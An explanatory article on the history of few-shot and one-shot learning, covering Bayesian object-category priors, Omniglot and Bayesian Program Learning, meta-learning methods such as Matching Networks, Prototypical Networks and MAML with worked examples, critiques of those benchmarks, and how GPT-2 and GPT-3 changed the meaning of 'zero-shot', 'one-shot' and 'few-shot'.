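# Few-shot learning before GPT-3: one-shot learning, meta-learning and the later change of meaning

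## Learning a new category from one example

Few-shot learning is the problem of learning a new category or task from a handful of labelled examples, usually with help from what a system has already learned about other categories or tasks. Researchers call it one-shot learning when there is only one example, as the survey *Learning from Few Examples* (2022) explains. Until 2020, "few-shot learning" referred to this machine learning problem, and most of the work on it concerned images. That year, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model, used the term for placing a few worked examples in the text that the model reads. The original problem dates from about two decades earlier.

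In the early 2000s, a program that recognised one kind of object in photographs typically needed hundreds or thousands of training images of it. *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona, 2006) explained this statistically. A model rich enough to describe a frog or a motorbike has hundreds of parameters, and estimating them takes many times that number of examples. Yet a young child learns many new categories a day, and it seems unlikely that each one requires a large set of pictures. *Learning from One Example Through Shared Densities on Transforms* (Miller, Matsakis and Viola, 2000) made the same point with the euro sign, which was then new. People who had seen it once could usually recognise it in many styles.

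### The basic terms

Suppose a wildlife reserve wants software to sort photographs of three rare animals (pangolin, okapi and civet) and has two labelled photographs of each. This is a 3-way 2-shot task. In general, the learner in an N-way k-shot task gets k labelled examples of each of N new classes, N × k in all, and must sort further items into those classes. The six labelled photographs are the support set. A seventh, unlabelled photograph is a query.

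Suppose the reserve also has a neural network already trained on common animals. The network's weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training consists of gradient updates. In each update, the network produces an answer, a formula measures the error, and calculus gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the error slightly.

The reserve can now fine-tune the network by running further gradient updates on the six photographs, or it can leave the weights unchanged and use the network's output to compare photographs. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and if the earlier training went well, similar photographs get similar lists. Real embeddings are long, but this example uses only two numbers. The pangolins are at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the okapis near (0.1, 0.9), the civets near (0.2,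 0.1), and the query at (0.85, 0.2). Software that copies the label of the nearest example would label the query "pangolin". Both approaches count as few-shot learning in the sense current before 2020.

Without the earlier training, six photographs would be too few to learn from. *Learning from Very Few Samples* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of more than 300 papers, explains this with two kinds of error. The learner needs a function f with a low expected error, which is the average loss over everything it might encounter, but it can measure only the empirical error, which is the average loss over its training examples. Each training example rules out the functions that get it wrong, but six examples rule out very little. A function that relies only on the lighting in the two okapi photographs may fit all six examples and fail on the seventh, which is called overfitting.

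One example is enough only if the learner can use knowledge from elsewhere to narrow the choice, and the whole field relies on this idea. Lu and colleagues' formal definition allows the learner an auxiliary dataset, usually large and well labelled, whose classes do not overlap with the new ones. If it contained the new classes, the problem would become ordinary learning from many examples. Methods differ in what the knowledge consists of and how they apply it to the new example.

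Miller and colleagues set out to recognise handwritten digits from one example of each, using very little outside knowledge, only how handwriting distorts a shape. They took 100 images of the letter "A" and computed the shift, rotation, stretch and slant that best lined up each image with the others. This gave them a sample of the ways people deform a character, almost none of it specific to that letter. They then applied these distortions to a single example of a digit, such as a 3 or a 7, to create a training set. When they matched a test digit against a class, they also penalised distortions that had been rare among the "A"s, because without such a penalty an 8 squeezed to a tenth of its width would match a 1 very well.

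Plain template matching, with one example per digit, got 29.7% of the test digits right. The manufactured examples and an alignment step raised this to 60.0%, and the penalty raised it further to 89.3%. The researchers chose a tidy, typical example of each digit by hand, which they acknowledged makes the task easier than drawing an example at random.

### A prior from three known categories

Fei-Fei and colleagues had a more ambitious goal. They wanted a method that would work for any category a person would readily recognise, in cluttered photographs, without anyone marking where the object was. They expressed outside knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible models of an object. The prior describes what such models tend to look like before any picture of the new object is available.

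The method begins by reducing a photograph to a short list of features. A detector picks out conspicuous regions, about 20 per image in the experiments, and records where each region lies and what it looks like. (The look is a patch of 11 × 11 grey pixels, compressed to 10 numbers.) An object category is then a constellation of four parts, with a shape and an appearance:

- The shape describes where the parts lie relative to each other. One part serves as the reference point, which leaves three parts and so six coordinates. A Gaussian distribution over six coordinates takes 6 numbers for the means and 21 for the variances and covariances, 27 in all.
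- The appearance gives each part a mean and a variance for each of its 10 numbers, so 4 × 20 = 80.

The model has 107 parameters in total, together called θ. In a model that the program learned from one picture of a face, the parts corresponded to features such as the eyes and nose. No label shows which of the 20 regions corresponds to which part, so the program has to add up the probabilities over all permitted assignments.

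To build the prior, the researchers took three categories for which they had plenty of images: spotted cats, faces and airplanes. They fitted ten models to each by maximum likelihood, the conventional method, which picks the θ under which the training images are most probable. This gave them 30 points in a space of 107 dimensions, and they fitted a smooth distribution p(θ) to these points. When they fitted models to pictures of background clutter, the results fell in a different region of the space. So although none of the 30 models describes a motorbike, the prior carries some information about objects in general, roughly that each part looks similar and keeps a similar position from one picture to the next.

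Now comes the single training image, I₁. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior:

p(θ | I₁) ∝ p(I₁ | θ) · p(θ)

The left-hand side is the posterior, which is high for a θ that both explains the image and resembles the models of known objects. Because the assignment of regions to parts is unknown, no formula gives the posterior directly. The researchers approximated it with variational Bayes, which alternates between estimating the assignments and updating the distribution over θ. With fewer than ten training images, this took under a minute on a computer of the time. The method fits a new model for every new category, but it uses neither gradient descent nor a neural network.

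To decide whether a further image I contains the object, the program computes a likelihood ratio:

R = ∫ p(I | θ) · p(θ | I₁) dθ  /  p(I | background)

The numerator of R is the probability of the image if the object is present. It is an average over all possible models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Averaging is safer than relying on the single best model, because one picture leaves many models plausible. The denominator is the probability of the image if it shows only clutter. If R exceeds a threshold, the system decides that the object is present.

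For each detection test, the researchers used 50 photographs with the object and 50 without, and set the threshold so that misses and false alarms were equally frequent. With the prior and no training image, detection was at chance, 50%, so the prior alone did not contain enough information to detect the object. Training on one picture of a face raised detection to 82% on average. Maximum likelihood gives no result for comparison because the procedure fails to converge when trained on a single image.

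The larger test covered 101 categories. The researchers found most of them by leafing through a dictionary for words with a drawing next to them, then collected pictures through Google's image search. With one to five examples, detection was mostly 70% to 95% accurate, although some categories did much worse. For mayflies, the error with one example was 42%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sorting each photograph into one of the 101 categories was far harder than detection. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time, and the program was right 10.4% of the time with 3 examples per category, 13.9% with 6 and 17.7% with 15.

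The researchers could separate the effect of the prior from the effect of averaging over θ because they also ran maximum a posteriori estimation, which uses the same prior but keeps only the single best θ. The full Bayesian version consistently beat it when examples were few, so some of the benefit comes from the averaging.

Fei-Fei and colleagues called their implementation "just a toy". It had too few parts to capture how complex real objects look, and its prior rested on only three categories. Maximum likelihood also caught up with their method at about 15 training images on average, when they would have expected that to take around 100. They blamed the crude prior, writing that "Bayesian methods live and die by the quality of the prior", and tested this explanation on artificial shapes. When the task was to learn triangles, a prior made from triangles kept the Bayesian method ahead until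 maximum likelihood had more than 100 examples, but with a prior made from squares or trapeziums, maximum likelihood caught up before 30.

This is in slight tension with another of their conclusions, that the known categories need not look like the new one. Both can be true, since cats, faces and airplanes evidently did help with unrelated objects. But the triangle test suggests that related categories would help much more, and the researchers left that question open. In *One-Shot Learning in Discriminative Neural Networks*, Burgess, Lloyd and Ghahramani (2017) replaced the four-part models with a network that had already learned other image categories, and applied the same kind of Bayesian update to it. They also noted a complaint that several one-shot methods had failed to beat copying the label of the most similar example.

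### Earlier uses of "one-shot"

Lu and colleagues credit the Bayesian work of Fei-Fei and her co-authors with the first use of the term "one-shot learning". The term predates their 2006 paper, since the same three researchers used it in the title of a 2003 conference paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised One-Shot Learning of Object Categories*. That paper tested the method on four categories and built the prior for each from the other three, so the prior for faces came only from motorbikes, spotted cats and airplanes.

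The phrase "one-shot learning" was in use before the 2003 paper. *Sparse Representations for Fast, One-Shot Learning* (Yip and Sussman, 1997) studied how children learn the sound rules of English. Its program learned from about a dozen common nouns and their plurals that the plural ending is a "z" sound after a voiced sound, an "s" sound after a voiceless consonant, and an extra syllable after a hissing sound such as "sh". The paper calls this "one-shot learning from a few examples", which suggests that "one-shot" meant something like "fast" rather than "from one example". In 2000, Miller and colleagues worked on the problem later called one-shot learning, but they wrote of a "single training example".

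### Omniglot and the inference of pen strokes

The best-known test for one-shot learning uses Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum collected it and used it in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). Some of the alphabets, such as Korean and Hebrew, are in everyday use, and some come from television shows or video games. Twenty online workers copied each printed character with a mouse or trackpad, and the software recorded their drawing movements as well as the finished image. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare compare Omniglot with MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, which has hundreds of examples or more for each class. Omniglot has few examples of many classes, which suits training on some characters and testing on others. Lake and colleagues used 30 alphabets,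 with 964 characters, for background training and kept the other 20 for evaluation.

Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats a character as a small program for moving a pen. *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*, from 2013, presented a similar, earlier model by the same researchers. BPL acquires general knowledge about handwriting from the background alphabets. This includes a library of 1,250 basic pen movements, statistics on which movement tends to follow which, and probabilities for how a stroke attaches to earlier strokes (half the time, it begins somewhere along one of them). It also includes an estimate of how much a character varies from one drawing to the next.

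Given one image of an unfamiliar character, BPL has no recording of the pen and must reconstruct the strokes from the ink:

1. It thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and marks the ends and forks, which yields a small graph.
2. It sends an imaginary pen along the graph at random until the pen has covered every line. The pen prefers to carry straight on, and pays a cost for lifting off or retracing. BPL repeats this up to 150 times, and each walk is a guess at how somebody drew the character.
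3. It cuts the strokes of each guess into basic movements and scores how plausible they are as handwriting.
4. It adjusts the most promising guesses until they match the ink closely, and keeps the best five.

To classify a query, BPL bends the five reconstructions of each known example, within the normal range of human handwriting, to fit the query as closely as possible. The quality of the fit gives an estimate of log P(query | example). BPL also fits the query's strokes to each example, then picks the character with the best combined score. The bending uses gradient-based optimisation to adjust the path of the pen in one drawing, while the general knowledge from the 30 alphabets stays fixed.

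The test was a 20-way one-shot task. Lake and colleagues took ten of the evaluation alphabets and made 40 trials from each. A trial consisted of one query and one example each of 20 characters from the same alphabet, with one person having drawn all the examples and another the query. Forty online participants did the task too, with one trial from each alphabet. Lake and colleagues report these error rates:

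| | Errors, 20-way one-shot |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 95% |
| Direct distance between images | 38.8% |
| Hierarchical Deep model | 34.8% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% |
| People | 4.5% |
| BPL | 3.3% |

The convolutional network had learned to tell the 964 background characters apart. Without training it further, the researchers compared images of new characters through its 3,000-number embeddings, much like the second option in the wildlife example. The Siamese network, designed specifically for this task, had learned to judge whether two images show the same character. The Hierarchical Deep model combines a neural network with a Bayesian prior over groups of related classes.

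These numbers support the claim of human-level performance on this one task, but the comparison between methods is uneven. BPL learned from both images and pen recordings of the background characters, while the networks had only the images. It is hard to tell from the table alone how much that mattered, but further experiments help. When Lake and colleagues restricted BPL to a single continuous stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%, about the level of the convolutional network. When they disrupted its estimate of how much drawings of one character vary, the error rate rose to 11.0%. When they cut the background training from 30 alphabets to 5, BPL's error rate stayed low (4.3% and 4.0% for two different sets of five), while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%.

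Given one example of a new character, BPL could also draw new versions of it. Human judges who had to tell these from people's drawings were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. None of the networks in the table above matched that combination of abilities, but BPL owed much of its success to its designers, who had built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes and that strokes come from a moving pen. Lake and colleagues acknowledged that this causal structure was "prewired", and could only suggest that a future model might learn it.

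## Training on many small tasks: Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and MAML

BPL could learn a character from one drawing partly because its designers had built knowledge of strokes into it. Other researchers wanted a neural network to acquire such background knowledge from training alone. To make training resemble the eventual use, they gave the network thousands of small tasks with a few examples each and adjusted its weights until it handled such tasks well.

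Meta-learning trains a network on many tasks so that it can learn a new task quickly. In the inner loop, the network adapts to one task using that task's few examples. In the outer loop, slower training across many tasks improves this adaptation. The outer loop changes the network's weights, but the inner loop can adapt the network without changing them.

### Adapting without changing the weights

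In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell showed that a network can learn new functions while its weights stay fixed. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward numbers, called activations, that depend on everything read so far. The LSTM (long short-term memory), whose memory cells can hold a value over many steps, was the type that worked.

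*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) describes a test with the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND, OR and XOR. At each step, the network received two inputs and the correct answer for the previous pair, and had to predict the answer for the current pair. The function changed every 256 steps. The researchers trained the network with gradient updates on many such sequences, then tested it. Its error jumped whenever the function changed and fell again within about ten steps.

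That result is less impressive than it sounds, because training had included all sixteen functions. The network's memory cells held a binary code for the function in use, so it was closer to recognising a function than to learning one. The test with quadratic functions is stronger evidence of learning. Their six coefficients can take any value between −1 and 1, so the test functions were new, and a larger LSTM learned them from about 30 examples each.

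*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) applied the same design to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. Slow training set the weights, and the activations held what the network had learned about the current problem, such as the layout of a maze.

The approach did less well on photographs. Huisman, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested a plain LSTM on the standard image benchmarks in *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?*, and it performed worse than later methods. One likely reason is that an LSTM processes the examples in a support set in sequence, even though their order is arbitrary.

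### Matching Networks: a weighted vote

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, also kept the weights fixed for a new task, but treated the labelled examples as a set. For a query x̂ and labelled examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels:

ŷ = Σᵢ a(x̂, xᵢ) · yᵢ

a(x̂, xᵢ) = exp(c(x̂, xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(c(x̂, xⱼ))

Here c is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The second formula is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

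Suppose the wildlife reserve has one labelled photograph each of a pangolin, an okapi and a civet, and the query's similarities to them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The exponentials of these similarities are 2.46, 1.65 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the answer is "pangolin" with a probability of 47%. To sort three other animals, the reserve only has to swap the labelled photographs, without changing the network.

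The training follows a principle that Vinyals and colleagues put as "test and train conditions must match". Its unit is the episode, a small practice task with its own support set and queries:

1. Pick a few classes at random from the training data, for example cats and dogs.
2. Draw a few labelled examples of each as the support set, and further examples as queries.
3. Predict the queries' labels from the support set, and update the weights to make the correct labels more probable.

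The next episode uses other classes, so the embeddings have to support comparisons between whatever classes come up.

On Omniglot, Matching Networks reached 98.1% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 93.8% on 20-way 1-shot tasks, compared with 96.7% and 88.0% for a Siamese network. Fine-tuning on the support set made almost no difference.

Vinyals and colleagues created a harder test, miniImageNet, from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. miniImageNet has 100 classes with 600 small colour images each, and they trained on 80 classes and tested on the other 20. On 5-way 1-shot tasks, where guessing gives 20%, Matching Networks got 41.2%, compared with 36.6% for nearest-neighbour matching on an ordinary classifier's features. Letting the whole support set influence how the network embeds each image raised accuracy to 44.2%, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 46.6%.

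The method struggled when classes were similar. On full-size ImageNet with 118 random classes held out, it beat the features of a strong ordinary classifier by 93.2% to 87.6%. When the held-out classes were the 118 kinds of dog, it lost by 58.8% to 59.8%. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that this was because the training episodes used randomly drawn classes, which are usually easy to tell apart, so the network had little practice with fine distinctions.

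"Matching Networks for One Shot Learning" also includes a language task, which is unusual in this literature. The network was given five sentences, each with a missing word supplied as its label, and had to choose which of the five words was missing from another sentence. It was right 32.4% of the time with one example sentence per word and 38.2% with three, compared with 20% for guessing. An ordinary language model that had trained on all the words reached 72.8%.

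### Prototypical Networks: one average per class

In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), Snell, Swersky and Zemel simplified the comparison by averaging the embeddings of each class's examples into a single point, the prototype. Their network measures the squared distance from the query's embedding to each prototype, and a softmax over the negative distances gives the class probabilities.

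Suppose class A has examples at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and class B at (2, 2) and (4, 2). The prototypes are (1, 0) and (3, 2). A query at (2, 0.5) has a squared distance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 to A and 1² + 1.5² = 3.25 to B. The probability of A is

e^(−1.25) / (e^(−1.25) + e^(−3.25)) ≈ 0.88

The average is a natural choice because it has the smallest total squared distance to the examples. If f is the query's embedding and c a prototype, then −‖f − c‖² = −f·f + 2c·f − c·c. The first term is the same for every class and drops out of the softmax. The other two terms give a weighted sum of the numbers in f plus a constant, which is what the last layer of an ordinary classifier computes. So a Prototypical Network in effect builds a new last layer for each task by averaging rather than by gradient updates.

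With one example per class, the average is the example itself, so the method differs from Matching Networks only in its measure of distance. Snell and colleagues scored 49.4% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, compared with 43.6% for Matching Networks on the same classes. Averaging cannot explain that gap, and their comparisons suggest that it came from using squared distance instead of cosine similarity and from training on harder episodes, with 30 classes each rather than the five used in testing.

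### MAML: a starting point for gradient updates

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, took the opposite course and let the weights change for every task. Their method, MAML, trains the starting weights θ so that one or a few gradient updates on a handful of examples work well. For each practice task, the inner loop takes a step on the support set:

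θ' = θ − α∇L(θ)

L is the loss on the task and α is the step size. The outer loop then measures the loss of the adapted weights θ' on further examples from the same task, sums these losses over a batch of tasks, and updates the original θ to lower the total.

A network with a single weight, θ, illustrates this. Its loss is (θ − y)², the two tasks are y = 0 and y = 4, and the step size α is 0.25. The gradient is 2(θ − y), so one step covers half the distance to y. The best start is θ = 2. One step from there moves θ to 1 for the first task and to 3 for the second, and the loss falls from 4 to 1 on each. Starting at θ = 0 would give a loss of 0 on the first task but leave a loss of 4 on the second after one step.

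To find this start, the outer loop has to differentiate through the inner step, and the chain rule adds a factor:

dL(θ')/dθ = L'(θ') · (1 − αL''(θ))

In the example L'' is 2, so the factor is 0.5. Suppose θ is currently 3. The inner steps lead to 1.5 and 3.5, where the slopes of the two losses are 3 and −1. Multiplying each slope by 0.5 and adding the results gives 1. This is positive, so the outer loop lowers θ towards 2. In a real network the factor involves a large matrix of second derivatives. Finn and colleagues found that leaving this factor out saved about a third of the computing time and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 48.7% to 48.1% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks.

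The example is too simple to show why anyone would need MAML, because ordinary training on both tasks at once would also end at θ = 2. Finn and colleagues' experiment with sine waves does show it. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, and the network had to continue it from a few points. Ordinary training on all the waves gave the network contradictory answers for the same input, and when the researchers then fine-tuned it on five points, it overfitted badly. After MAML training, five points were enough, even for parts of the wave where there were none. (On this particular task, Huisman and colleagues later found that a plain LSTM does better than MAML.)

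MAML also works outside classification. In simulation, two- and four-legged robots adapted to a new running direction or speed within a few gradient updates. On images it did about as well as methods designed for classification:

| | What changes for a new task | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks | The support set | 93.8% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
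| Prototypical Networks | The class averages | 96.0% | 49.4% | 68.2% |
| MAML | All the weights | 95.8% | 48.7% | 63.1% |

The figures in the miniImageNet columns differ from those Vinyals and colleagues reported because they use a later split of the classes, with 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

### Doubts about learning to learn

By this point, people commonly said that such networks had learned to learn. The networks may instead have simply learned good embeddings, which ordinary training might also provide.

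Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, tested this by running the main methods under the same conditions as two simple baselines. The first baseline trains an ordinary classifier on the training classes, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains a new last layer on the support set. The second does the same with a last layer based on cosine similarity. Neither uses episodes. These are the results for 5-way 5-shot tasks:

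| | miniImageNet, small network | miniImageNet, deeper network | Trained on miniImageNet, tested on bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.5% | 74.3% | 65.6% |
| Baseline with cosine similarity | 66.4% | 75.7% | 62.0% |
| Matching Networks | 63.5% | 68.9% | 53.1% |
| Prototypical Networks | 64.2% | 73.7% | 62.0% |
| MAML | 62.7% | 65.7% | 51.3% |

Earlier papers had reported much lower scores for the baseline, partly because they trained it without the usual cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding these raised its score from 54.5% to 62.5%. The results in the last column are the most damaging to meta-learning, since its purpose was to help networks learn unfamiliar things. Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*. Their fine-tuned ordinary network beat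 the best published results on miniImageNet when it could also use the unlabelled queries, and they presented this as a sign of weak benchmarks rather than as a solution.

However, Matching Networks and MAML improved a lot on the birds when Chen and colleagues let them adapt for longer at test time, so part of the problem was too little adaptation. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, the episodic methods scored 97.2% to 98.6%, compared with about 95% for the baselines. When both the training and test classes were bird species, Matching Networks with the deeper network got 73.5% from one example, while the better baseline got 67.0%. Those episodes consisted of similar-looking classes, the kind of practice Vinyals and colleagues had wanted for the dogs. The result fits their suspicion, but Chen and colleagues did not design the comparison to test it.

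MAML seemed to have the best claim to learning quickly, since it changes its weights for each new task. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested how much those changes matter. They trained a network with MAML, then froze all layers but the last while it adapted to test tasks. Accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet tasks fell only slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The last layer still had to adapt because its outputs stand for different classes in each task. When they removed that layer at test time and instead compared embeddings by cosine similarity, much as Matching Networks do, they got 48.4% and 61.5% without any gradient updates for the new task.

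So on these benchmarks, most of what MAML learns is a set of reusable features. The inner loop can still help during training, since features from ordinary classification gave only 39.7% on the 1-shot tasks with the same cosine comparison at test time. That result is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' strong baselines, though differences in how the two groups trained their ordinary classifiers may explain part of the discrepancy.

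Feature reuse may also result from the tests, in which new classes closely resemble the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the earlier layers instead of the last. BOIL outperforms MAML when the test tasks come from a different dataset.

The high scores on Omniglot also need correcting, because the newer papers had made the test easier, as Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) pointed out in *The Omniglot challenge*. The characters in a task came from different alphabets, whereas the original task used a single alphabet. The networks also trained on about 4,800 classes instead of 964, because researchers counted each character rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as a new class. Under these conditions, Prototypical Networks had an error rate of 4.0%. When Lake and colleagues retrained them for the original task, the error rate was 13.7%, slightly worse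 than the 13.5% of the ordinary convolutional network from 2015. With only five background alphabets, it was about 30%, compared with 23% for the ordinary network and about 4% for BPL.

More training data closes much of the gap. With the rotated characters added, Prototypical Networks had an error rate of 6.0% when all the characters came from one alphabet. Another network, which also trained on distorted images, had an error rate of 1.5%, lower than BPL's 3.3%. Lake and colleagues object that most people know only one or a few alphabets, so a network that needs thousands of characters isn't learning the way people do. This objection matters much more for a theory of human learning than for someone who has the data and just wants an accurate classifier.

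### Episodes for tables

Episodic training has since worked well on tables of data. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, and it predicts missing values in a column of a table. For example, a hospital might have rows for past patients with known diagnoses and a row for a new patient without one. The past patients' rows act as the support set and the new patient's row as the query. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) explains that the network handles a new dataset in a single pass, without training on it.

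Its training closely resembles Vinyals and colleagues' episodes, except that the tasks are artificial. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a program repeatedly generates a dataset, and the network learns to predict rows held back from it. This pushes the predictions towards those Bayes' rule would give with the program's datasets as the prior. The program can produce as many tasks as the training needs, whereas Fei-Fei and colleagues built their prior from three categories of photographs.

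For years, methods based on decision trees outperformed neural networks on tabular data. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reports that TabPFN and similar models now often match or beat the tree-based methods, although the models' accuracy depends heavily on how many labelled rows they receive. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists other uses, including forecasting time series without retraining. The support set can contain far more than a handful of examples, so this is not always few-shot learning. The computation needed to process the support set grows with the square of the number of labelled rows. Researchers who work on these models call the approach "in-context learning", a term from the GPT-3 paper.

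## How GPT-3 reused "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot"

The GPT-3 paper sorted its tests into "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot", terms that researchers already used. "One-shot" and "few-shot" came from the work on characters and photographs. "Zero-shot learning" had a separate history and meant recognising a class from a description, without any examples.

### Recognising a class from a description

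In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) called the problem "zero-data learning". They tested their approach on character recognition and a ranking problem in drug discovery. They also imagined an agent that is given a problem's specification and attempts it with very few examples or none, which is close to how people now use prompts.

The name "zero-shot learning" appeared soon afterwards, in 2009. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, described each class by a list of properties. Its example uses five yes-or-no questions about whether an animal has fur, has a tail, breathes underwater, eats meat and moves slowly. A dog is then (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). A program trained on other animals predicts the five answers for a new input, then picks the class with the closest list. Suppose it has never trained on dogs and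 predicts (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) for a photograph of one. The prediction differs from the dog's list in one place and from a shark's list, (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), in three, so the program still answers "dog".

In the experiment, nine people looked at 60 words, such as "bear" and "truck", each with a small drawing, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Online workers answered 218 questions about each word, such as whether you can hold the object in your hand. The researchers trained the program on the scans for 58 words, then tested whether it could match a scan to the correct one of the other two. It was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) did something similar for pictures of animals, using 85 attributes and no training images of the animals in the test.

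In this literature, "zero" is the number of training examples of the new class, so recognising a class that appeared in training isn't zero-shot. Facebook still explained the term this way in April 2019, using the example of a system that recognises a flamingo without having been given a picture of one.

### GPT-2's example pairs

Two months earlier, OpenAI had used "zero-shot" more loosely. It had trained its language model GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages, then tested it on tasks such as translation and summarising. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), "zero-shot" meant that the model had not trained on data specific to any of these tasks. The technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues, adds that the model's weights and design stayed the same for every test.

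Some of these tests used no examples. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. But for translation, they first gave the model several pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" to help it infer that it should translate, followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. For factual questions, they started the input with sample questions and answers, which showed that the answers should be short. They still presented both the translation and question-answering tests as zero-shot.

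The results were poor. GPT-2 scored 5 out of 100 for English to French on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. This was slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the factual questions correctly.

Even without the example pairs, the translation test would not have been zero-shot in the older sense, because the training text contained translations, such as a French phrase followed by its English meaning. Radford and colleagues printed several of these. They had tried to filter out pages in other languages, but about 10 megabytes of French remained. They hypothesized that a large enough model would learn tasks from such "naturally occurring demonstrations" because doing so helps it predict text, so they did not regard the passages as a flaw in the test.

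### Counting the demonstrations

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, dealt with the terminology in their first footnote. They called "zero-shot transfer" "potentially ambiguous", because the method uses no gradient updates but often does put demonstrations in the input, and so is "not truly learning from zero examples". They proposed these terms instead:

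- "Meta-learning" covers the whole arrangement. Training on text is the outer loop, and any adaptation while the model reads its input is the inner loop.
- "In-context learning" is the inner loop only.
- "Zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" give the number of demonstrations in the input.

The footnote also states that the terms are "intended to remain agnostic" about whether the model learns a new task from its input or recognises one from its training. By this definition, a model that only recognises tasks from its training still counts as a few-shot learner.

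The body of the paper defines four settings:

| Setting | What the model gets for a task | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples | Yes |
| Few-shot | Typically 10 to 100 demonstrations, sometimes with an instruction | No |
| One-shot | One demonstration and an instruction | No |
| Zero-shot | An instruction only | No |

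The range was 10 to 100 because that is how many demonstrations usually fitted into the text GPT-3 could process at once, which was limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Brown and colleagues gave one-shot its own category because people often receive tasks this way, with an explanation and one example. They thought that zero-shot could be "unfairly hard" even for a person. For example, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may not know what to include.

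They did not fine-tune GPT-3. These are some of its results in the other three settings:

| | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 81.5 F1 | 84.0 F1 | 85.0 F1 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% |

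F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. On TriviaQA, GPT-3's few-shot score beat the 60.5% of the best fine-tuned model that also answered without retrieving documents. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored below the fine-tuned record of 90.7 F1.

Demonstrations helped GPT-3 much more on some tasks than on others. On TriviaQA and CoQA, it reached most of its best score without any. On WebQuestions, they almost tripled its accuracy, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions or the style of the answers were unlike its training text. In LAMBADA, the missing word must end the sentence, but the passage alone doesn't indicate this. Several demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank format made it clear, but GPT-3 did worse with one demonstration than with none. So demonstrations helped GPT-3 partly by showing it the form of the answer.

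### An image task and a translation prompt

A 5-way 1-shot image task might provide photographs of five unfamiliar animals, one photograph of each. To test translation, Brown and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 a prompt with English sentences and their French translations, followed by an English sentence to translate. GPT-3 scored 25.2 BLEU with no translation pairs (zero-shot), 28.3 with one (one-shot) and 32.6 with 64 (few-shot).

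| | 5-way 1-shot image task | English-to-French prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The examples | Five photographs, one per class, with labels | Up to 64 sentence pairs |
| The answer | One of the five labels | A sentence in French |
| Where adaptation happens | In the comparison with the support set (Matching Networks) or in the weights (MAML) | In the activations, while the model reads |
| What the outer loop trained on | Episodes that researchers built to resemble the test | Predicting the next token in general text |
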